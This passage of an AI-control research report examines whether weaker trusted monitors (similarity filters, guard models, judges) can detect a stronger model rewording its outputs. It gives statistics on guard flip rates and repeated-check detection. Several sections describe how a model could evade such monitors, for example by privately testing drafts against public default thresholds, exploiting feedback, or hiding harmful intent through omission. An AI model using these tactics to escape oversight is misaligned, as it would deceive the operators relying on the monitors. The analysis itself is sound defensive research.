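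The PAN organizers decided that the 2025 task had been unrealistic. *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026) adds that matching exact passages means less when a model can rewrite them thoroughly, so the 2026 task was to find the sources of a whole paper. In *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026*, Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues (2026) had language models merge two to four papers into a new one. Teams searched 100,000 articles for the sources of 200 such papers.

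The best system found 85.4% of the sources in its top ten results and 96.3% in its top 100. It searched separately for each sentence, using both BM25 and embeddings, and then combined the rankings. Single sentences worked better than longer passages or the whole document.

This is consistent with the poor results for 20-word texts. A paper has hundreds of sentences, and a true source appears in the results for many of them, so it hardly matters if most individual matches are weak. A monitor that must judge a single leaked sentence can't combine evidence this way.

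Word matching was useful here as well. One team's top ten results contained 43.3% of the sources with embeddings alone and 61.2% after it added BM25. The organizers noticed that language models tend to leave numbers unchanged when they paraphrase, and built a baseline that matched only numbers. The commercial humanizers that Wang, Zhu and Chen tested changed numbers more often. If the secret is a number, though, a rewrite that changes it does not leak it.

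Two features of the task make these results look better than a monitor's would. First, the systems only ranked candidates and never had to decide whether any of them matched. Each paper had at most four sources, so at least six of the top ten results were not sources. That is acceptable for an investigator with time to read them, but not for an automatic block. Second, the organizers used language models to choose test papers that still contained recoverable traces of their sources. Greiner-Petter and colleagues acknowledge that a real plagiarist would not take care to leave such traces, and they built a second, less controlled dataset for that reason. In both datasets, a correct answer identifies where a paper came from but does not measure how much of the original content it still conveys.

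### Memorized text and rephrased test questions

Some developers use filters to stop a model from reproducing its training data. These filters compare the output with the training data and usually block exact matches above a set length. In 2022, Ippolito and colleagues built a filter that blocked any run of ten tokens found in the training data, but the models still produced near copies with small changes in spacing, spelling or wording. They counted an output as a near copy if its BLEU score against the original was above 0.75. A faithful retelling in new words would have scored too low to count, so their results understate how much content can get through.

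The rule can also miss short secrets that are copied unchanged. A password of fewer than ten tokens, for example, can appear in a new sentence without creating a forbidden run. A shorter run length would catch more of these secrets but would also block common phrases. An exact-match filter therefore works well against verbatim copying of long passages but does little to protect the information in them.

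Developers also search training data for benchmark questions, since a model that has seen the test will get an inflated score. The usual check looks for long runs of words shared with the benchmark. In 2023, Yang and colleagues had a language model rephrase test questions and found that such checks missed the rephrased versions. Embedding similarity was also unreliable, because a high threshold missed rephrased questions and a low one flagged different questions on the same subject.

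To check whether meaning survived, they trained a model with 13 billion parameters on the rephrased questions. It then scored about as well as GPT-4 on the original benchmark. This is unusually convincing evidence that the rephrased questions kept most of what mattered, because otherwise training on them would not have helped so much. Xiao's test with chains of email agents also measured a text by its effect.

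Yang and colleagues proposed a two-stage replacement. It uses embeddings to find the test questions closest to each training example, then uses a strong language model to classify whether one text in each pair is a rephrasing of the other. Because the similarity score only selects candidates, its threshold can be loose. The second stage takes more compute, and its accuracy depends on the model's reading comprehension.

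### When there is nothing to match

A stored reference is most useful when the operator knows in advance exactly which content must not appear, as with confidential documents, planted instructions and test questions. The system can look for particular names, figures and claims, and a writer who removes them all usually removes the message too. It also helps if the list of references is short, because the match threshold can be lower, and if the text is long enough to provide several matches.

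A store of a model's own past output can instead be used to show that a text found elsewhere probably came from that model. A match doesn't show that the text is harmful, since the store includes harmless outputs too. The store also has no text from other companies' models or from copies of open-weight models running on other people's computers.

None of these systems can recognize new harmful content. If a model invents a fraud, writes new malicious code or gives dangerous advice that nobody has recorded, the store has no earlier version to compare it with. The output gets a low similarity score without being disguised, so its full meaning reaches the reader. Lowering the threshold until the monitor flags anything on a related subject would catch some of this content, but it would also flag news reports, safety guidance and ordinary questions.

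## What the evidence implies when a weaker trusted model checks a stronger one

How much meaning a stronger model could keep while evading a weaker monitor depends mostly on what affects the monitor's score. The evidence supports a rough estimate for each type of monitor, but not a single percentage for all of them.

### An estimate for each type of monitor

| What the score responds to | What happened in tests | Confidence |
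|---|---|---|
| Style or token statistics | Rewriting evaded detection on single texts at little measured cost in meaning | Moderate |
| Closeness to stored content | One faithful rewrite usually triggered a match, but five rounds of rewriting often escaped | Moderate for one rewrite, low for repeated rewriting |
| Drift from a reference text | Small edits reversed the meaning and still passed | High for plain cosine monitors like the one tested, low for better encoders |

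The best evidence on style and token statistics comes from the rewriter that Rivera Soto and colleagues optimized to avoid detection. Repeated passes lost little meaning on their scale, with average cosine similarity to the original Reddit comments at 0.93 after the first pass and 0.88 after the third. This evidence supports only moderate confidence because the circularity problem affects those scores.

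When the original text was stored, retrieval systems caught most long answers that had been paraphrased once. Some rewrites escaped after five rounds, but we can't tell from the published data how many of those kept their meaning.

The drift estimate depends mainly on the monitor that missed all 56 broken instructions in Frias's audit. If those 56 were a random sample, the true detection rate could still be as high as about 5%, at 95% confidence. The real rate for such edits is probably much lower, because every similarity score was far above the threshold below which the monitor raises an alarm.

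No published study seems to combine a capable writer that adapts to the monitor, a fixed threshold on a semantic score, and a measure of meaning independent of that score. Rivera Soto and colleagues had an adaptive writer but measured meaning with embeddings. Frias had a fixed threshold and labels for meaning, but the edits weren't written to evade the monitor. The retrieval studies had human ratings, but their paraphrasing program was weak by current standards and got no feedback. These gaps bias the estimates in different directions, because better writers would keep more meaning than the older programs did, and better measures would probably show losses that the embeddings missed.

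### Many chances to catch a model

A weak monitor can still be useful if it checks a lot of text. Suppose it flags each bad output with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it flags at least one of n bad outputs is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a monitor detects 5% of bad outputs, it has a 92% chance of correctly flagging at least one out of 50. But if it also flags 1% of acceptable outputs, an honest model has a 39% chance of at least one false alarm over 50 outputs. An operator who shut down any model after a single flag would therefore shut down many honest ones.

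Requiring several flags helps, especially with more outputs:

| Rule | Misbehaving model flagged | Honest model flagged |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 flag in 50 outputs | 92% | 39% |
| At least 2 flags in 50 | 72% | 9% |
| At least 3 flags in 50 | 46% | 1.4% |
| At least 6 flags in 200 | 94% | 1.6% |

These rules fix the number of outputs in advance. An operator who keeps a running count and can stop at any time gets extra chances to raise a false alarm. Statisticians have a solution, which *Efficient Online LLM Watermark Detection via Rao-Blackwellized E-Processes* (2026) applies to watermarks. The detector keeps a running measure of evidence M, built so that it doesn't tend to grow when nothing is wrong, and raises an alarm when

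M ≥ 1/α

where α is the highest acceptable chance of ever raising a false alarm.

In the example, M can start at 1. Each flag multiplies it by 5 (5% divided by 1%), and each unflagged output multiplies it by about 0.96 (95% divided by 99%). For α = 1%, the alarm goes off when M reaches 100. That takes three flags in the first eight outputs or four in the first 48. A model that misbehaves in every output would trigger the alarm after 110 to 150 outputs on average. An honest model would have at most a 1% chance of ever triggering it.

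All of this arithmetic assumes independence. *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes* (2026) likewise notes that its general method applies where independent statistics arrive in sequence. A watermark's secret key can make the statistics independent, but statistics computed from a model's ordinary replies may not be, because the replies share the same habits and often the same task.

Suppose each model rewords all its outputs in one way, and the monitor flags 10% of outputs for half of these ways and none for the other half. The average detection rate is still 5%, but the chance of at least one flag in 50 outputs is about 50%, instead of the 92% it would be if each output had an independent 5% chance of being flagged. Checking more outputs can't raise that chance above 50%, because half of the models use a way of rewording that the monitor never detects.

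False alarms also come in clusters. Suppose one honest model in ten has a job, such as quoting documents on request, that triggers the monitor on 10% of its outputs, and the others never trigger it. The average false alarm rate is 1%, but the chance that an honest model gets at least three flags in 50 outputs is 9%, compared with 1.4% if every honest model had the same 1% rate.

A model can also misbehave only rarely. If five of its 50 outputs are bad, the monitor has a 23% chance of correctly flagging at least one. If a single output is enough to do the harm, such as by leaking a password or reversing a dosage, only the 5% chance of catching that output matters. When every output is bad, an average of 19 get past the monitor before it correctly flags one.

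### What favours the overseer

The operator of an AI system usually has more text to work with than anyone else trying to detect rewriting, because it can log every output and the instructions that led to it. It can then pool evidence across documents, which made the optimized rewriter easier to detect on blogs. It can also check old logs with better monitors later, so a model would have to evade future monitors as well as the current one, although a late discovery doesn't undo the harm.

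Keeping the threshold secret helps some monitors. Operators who use a published default, like those Frias found in shipped code, give up this advantage. An operator could also vary the threshold, which keeps some of the deterrence of a strict cutoff with fewer false alarms. Suppose a match monitor picks its cutoff at random between 0.70 and 0.80 for each text. A model still has to stay below 0.70 to be sure of passing, but the monitor flags an acceptable text that scores 0.72 only 20% of the time. A fixed cutoff of 0.70 would flag it every time.

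Keeping the cutoff secret adds almost no protection if a drift monitor's scores don't separate faithful rewrites from broken ones. All of Frias's broken instructions would have passed at a cutoff of either 0.60 or 0.80, so a model could get them past the monitor without being told which was in use.

Limiting feedback probably helps more, because a model that gets the result of every check can reword its output until it passes, rather than guessing what will pass. Blocking a reply reveals that it failed the check, but logging it for later review doesn't, so an operator may have to choose between stopping a bad output and hiding how the monitor works.

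It also helps to use monitors that measure different things, since models trained to evade one detector based on token probabilities also evaded a similar detector, but not one based on style.

### What favours the model

The model's main advantage is that it can say the same thing in many ways and needs only one to pass. If 3% of its faithful rewrites would escape a match monitor, and it could privately test 50 independent drafts, it would have a 78% chance of finding one that escapes. Like the calculation for repeated checks, this one assumes independence. Drafts of one message share names, numbers and claims, so if the monitor responds to those, all 50 may fail together.

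Private testing also requires a good copy of the monitor. Common encoders and default thresholds are public, so a model could know a good deal about a standard monitor from its training data. Without a copy, the model has to test its drafts on the real monitor, and each failure leaves a record. In *Reliable Weak-to-Strong Monitoring of LLM Agents*, Kale, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that detection is substantially worse when agents know they are monitored.

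The optimized rewriter took 5.6 seconds per text on one graphics processor, compared with 1.3 for the older program DIPPER. Rivera Soto and colleagues argue that this computing time makes evasion harder on a large scale. It is unlikely to deter a model that needs to get only one message past the overseer, and a skilled writer might produce a suitable version on the first try.

The model has the advantage on any single output, but the overseer has the advantage over a long period if the monitor's score carries at least some information about the misbehaviour. With a plain cosine drift monitor, most of the overseer's advantages help little until someone replaces the score.

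### Replacing the score with a judge

The obvious replacement for a similarity-based monitor is a trusted model that reads the output and judges its meaning. Many AI systems already use something similar called a guard model, a usually small language model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tested whether six open guard models classified a reply the same way after it was reworded without changing its meaning.

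Pinneri and Louizos used a small language model to write replies to prompts from ToxiGen, a collection built around toxic language, and to paraphrase each reply several times. The same model filtered out paraphrases that it judged to have changed the meaning. Each guard model then gave every version a safety score from 0 to 1, where a score below 0.5 meant "unsafe". They counted a flip when at least one paraphrase of a reply got the opposite verdict from the original.

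The table shows the flip rates for replies that a guard confidently classified as unsafe (0.25 or less) or safe (0.75 or more). The averages give equal weight to those two groups and a third, ambiguous group. The last column shows accuracy after training on BeaverTails, a benchmark with human safety labels.

| Guard model | Flips, confidently unsafe | Flips, confidently safe | Average before training | Average after training | Accuracy after training |
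|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 3, 8B | 50.0% | 0.25% | 44.5% | 24.7% | 74.5% |
| LLaMA Guard 3, 1B | 75.0% | 0.80% | 50.9% | 18.2% | 72.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 60.0% | 0.06% | 27.9% | 9.1% | 82.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 35.7% | 0.77% | 28.4% | 15.2% | 79.8% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 38.9% | 0.58% | 29.8% | 15.7% | 49.1% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 53.1% | 0.49% | 35.0% | 6.5% | 49.1% |

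The guards almost never changed a confident "safe" verdict when the text was paraphrased, but they often changed a confident "unsafe" one, even though nobody had chosen the paraphrases to fool them. A change from "unsafe" to "safe" is worse for oversight, because the guard then lets through a reworded version of text it had rejected.

The figures for unsafe replies are probably imprecise, since rates such as 50%, 60% and 75% suggest that some groups contained only a few replies. Counting a flip if any paraphrase succeeds also gives a higher rate than testing one paraphrase at a time, although it fairly models a writer who can make several attempts.

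More seriously, some of the paraphrases may have changed the meaning. Pinneri and Louizos checked their filter on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, and only 64% of the pairs it accepted had been rated very similar. One of their examples turns "Don't let anyone in" into "Prevent any unauthorized access", which still lets authorized people in. The guard's score rose from 0.21 to 0.90, and it may have been right to treat the two differently. The study shows that guard verdicts are fragile, but the flip rates for faithful paraphrases could be well below those in the table.

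### What the training fix achieved

Pinneri and Louizos then trained each guard to give all versions of a reply similar scores. For n versions with scores pᵢ, the training minimizes their average distance from a shared target p̂:

loss = (1/n) Σ |pᵢ − p̂|

Using the average score as the target often gave the lowest flip rates, but by making the guards rate more text as safe, and accuracy fell. The researchers preferred a target that depends on how the scores are spread. It moves down towards the less safe group if a few versions score unusually high, and up if a few score unusually low.

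With this target, average flip rates fell by 45% to 81%, and accuracy rose slightly for five of the six guards. The flip rate fell most for the smaller ShieldGemma model, but that model was still right on only about half of the benchmark, too little to make it a useful judge.

The improvement carried over only partly to styles that the training hadn't included, such as legal language and pirate talk. In these styles, between 17% and 37% of confident "unsafe" verdicts still flipped, as did more than half of the ambiguous ones. For three of the six guards, flips from confident "safe" verdicts became more common after training. Pinneri and Louizos note that they did not test the fix against anyone trying to evade it.

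### Newer judges and reworded text

Later studies are more encouraging, at least for some models. In *Style Over Substance* (2026), Zhou, Ye and colleagues avoided doubtful paraphrases by leaving each reply unchanged and adding fixed framing text before or after it. This preserved all of the original content, so they didn't need a similarity score to confirm that it had survived.

In a test of eight automatic judges on 600 replies, most barely changed their verdicts, but the worst framing flipped 19.9% of GPT-4o-mini's correct "unsafe" verdicts, and a different one flipped 12.3% of Llama Guard 4's. Another guard, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, never changed more than 1.2% of its verdicts, which is within its normal variation between runs. Taking the majority verdict from three runs of GPT-4o-mini still left 18.2% flipped, but a stricter grading prompt that told the same model to consider only harmful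 content cut the figure to 1.7%. Once someone finds a serious weakness, an operator can therefore sometimes fix it without a stronger model.

In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) found even less sensitivity to wording. They tested 19 guards that decide whether an AI agent's next action is safe. Rewording the user's request in English never changed a general-purpose guard's verdicts by more than 1.4 percentage points beyond its own noise. But the agent's actions stayed the same throughout, so the test doesn't show what happens when the monitored model rewords its own output. The best guard, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave identical verdicts when the researchers removed the request, so its stability under rewording doesn't measure how well it would interpret reworded text.

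### Whether judges react when the meaning changes

A judge also has to change its verdict when the meaning changes. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), Chen, Chen and colleagues measure both requirements. Let J(x) be the verdict on a text x. The two measures are

invariance = the chance that J stays the same after an edit that keeps the meaning

sensitivity = the chance that J changes after an edit that alters the meaning

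Frias's drift monitor behaved like one that approves everything, with perfect invariance to rewording and no sensitivity to changes in meaning. Pinneri and Louizos's flip rates measure only invariance. Training a guard to ignore rewording could in principle also make it ignore small changes in meaning, although the gains in benchmark accuracy suggest this wasn't the main effect.

Chen and colleagues asked seven language models to judge whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. Human annotators decided which edits should change the answer. At a comparable setting for each judge, average invariance was 0.945, but average sensitivity was 0.319, meaning the judges missed about two-thirds of the edits that should have changed their answers.

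All seven judges were worse at detecting stronger commitment than wider scope, and sensitivity was 0.121 lower for changes in commitment. As an invented example, changing "this valve may stick in cold weather" to "valves may stick in cold weather" widens the scope, while changing it to "this valve will stick in cold weather" strengthens the commitment. The result is worrying because cosine scores also did worst on a change in strength, when "must" became "should". However, the study covered claims that became stronger, so it doesn't directly show how these judges would treat a weakened instruction.

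Adding a second judge can catch more changes in meaning. In *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026), the language model gpt-oss-120b accepted 58% to 68% of edits that had deliberately changed the strength of an opinion. The share fell to 18% or less when a second model also had to approve, but the combined check rejected half of the restaurant-review edits that people had labelled correct.

### The wrong question for a good judge

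A capable judge can still fail if the operator asks it for a similarity score and applies a fixed threshold. In *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026) asked seven language models to rate, from 0 to 100, the similarity of two documents that differed in one sentence. When the documents had 15 to 19 sentences and one sentence was negated in one copy, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99% of the pairs at 90 or higher, compared with 16% for the much older GPT-4o.

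The newer model may have detected the negation and still given a high score, because it was prompted to rate similarity, and two long documents that differ in one sentence are similar. But a drift monitor with a cutoff of 90 would have passed nearly every altered document.

The score also depended on the instructions. With Google's open model Gemma 4, negated documents averaged 81 under the original scoring guide, 91 when the guide didn't describe each score range, and 64 under a guide that reserved top marks for equivalent texts. A threshold chosen for one model and prompt can't safely be reused with another.

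A direct question, such as whether the rewrite changes any requirement, avoids this problem. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) found that four judges were fairly robust on yes-or-no safety questions and weaker at grading essays from 1 to 6. The differences could partly reflect the tasks, and most tests had only ten samples. In a separate test, the judges looked for violations that the researchers had added to records of an AI agent's work. Three judges classified 14 of 16 records correctly and the fourth classified 11, so even direct questions left some violations undetected.

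### Trust and capability

Operators choose weaker monitors partly because they are easier to trust, but the weaker judges in these studies were often more fragile. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger translated users' requests into other languages, the share of attacks caught dropped significantly only for guards with fewer than 10 billion parameters, by at most 7.4 percentage points. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) reworded a judge's safety policy without changing its meaning. Up to 9.1% of the verdicts by small, inexpensive judges changed beyond their normal variation, while a frontier model showed no excess changes.

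Size doesn't fully explain how well a monitor performs. Gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which is far from the largest model available, was the guard that best resisted added framing, and GPT-4o-mini improved about tenfold with a different prompt. A small trusted model with a well-tested prompt is therefore a more promising monitor than a cosine threshold. These studies didn't test whether it would hold up against a much stronger writer that adapts to it.

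### Limits of the analogy

Most of the evidence concerns prose, while an AI agent also writes code and takes actions. Rewording can't change what an action does, such as deleting a database, and an operator can check the effect. Zhou and colleagues found some support for treating code differently. The framing that fooled GPT-4o-mini flipped 46% of its verdicts on disinformation but none of its 17 verdicts on malware and hacking. With only 17 cases, a true flip rate of up to about 16% is still plausible.

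Code can also be rewritten to evade similarity checks. AI agents have rebuilt software that worked like the original but scored low on a tool for detecting copied code. Testing what the code does gives better protection, but a similarity monitor doesn't run such tests. Results on prose apply most directly to outputs such as advice, summaries, reports and instructions to other agents.

The other objection is that hiding an author is different from hiding an intention. The stylometry results probably underestimate monitors that respond to content, because a leaked secret has to stay readable. But they may also overestimate monitors, because a harmful intention doesn't have to appear in the text at all. A model could recommend a worse supplier in a reasonable tone, or leave an inconvenient fact out of a summary. Neither output resembles forbidden content, and both may be close to what an honest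 model would write. A judge would need to know about the other suppliers or the missing fact, which it can't learn by comparing two texts.
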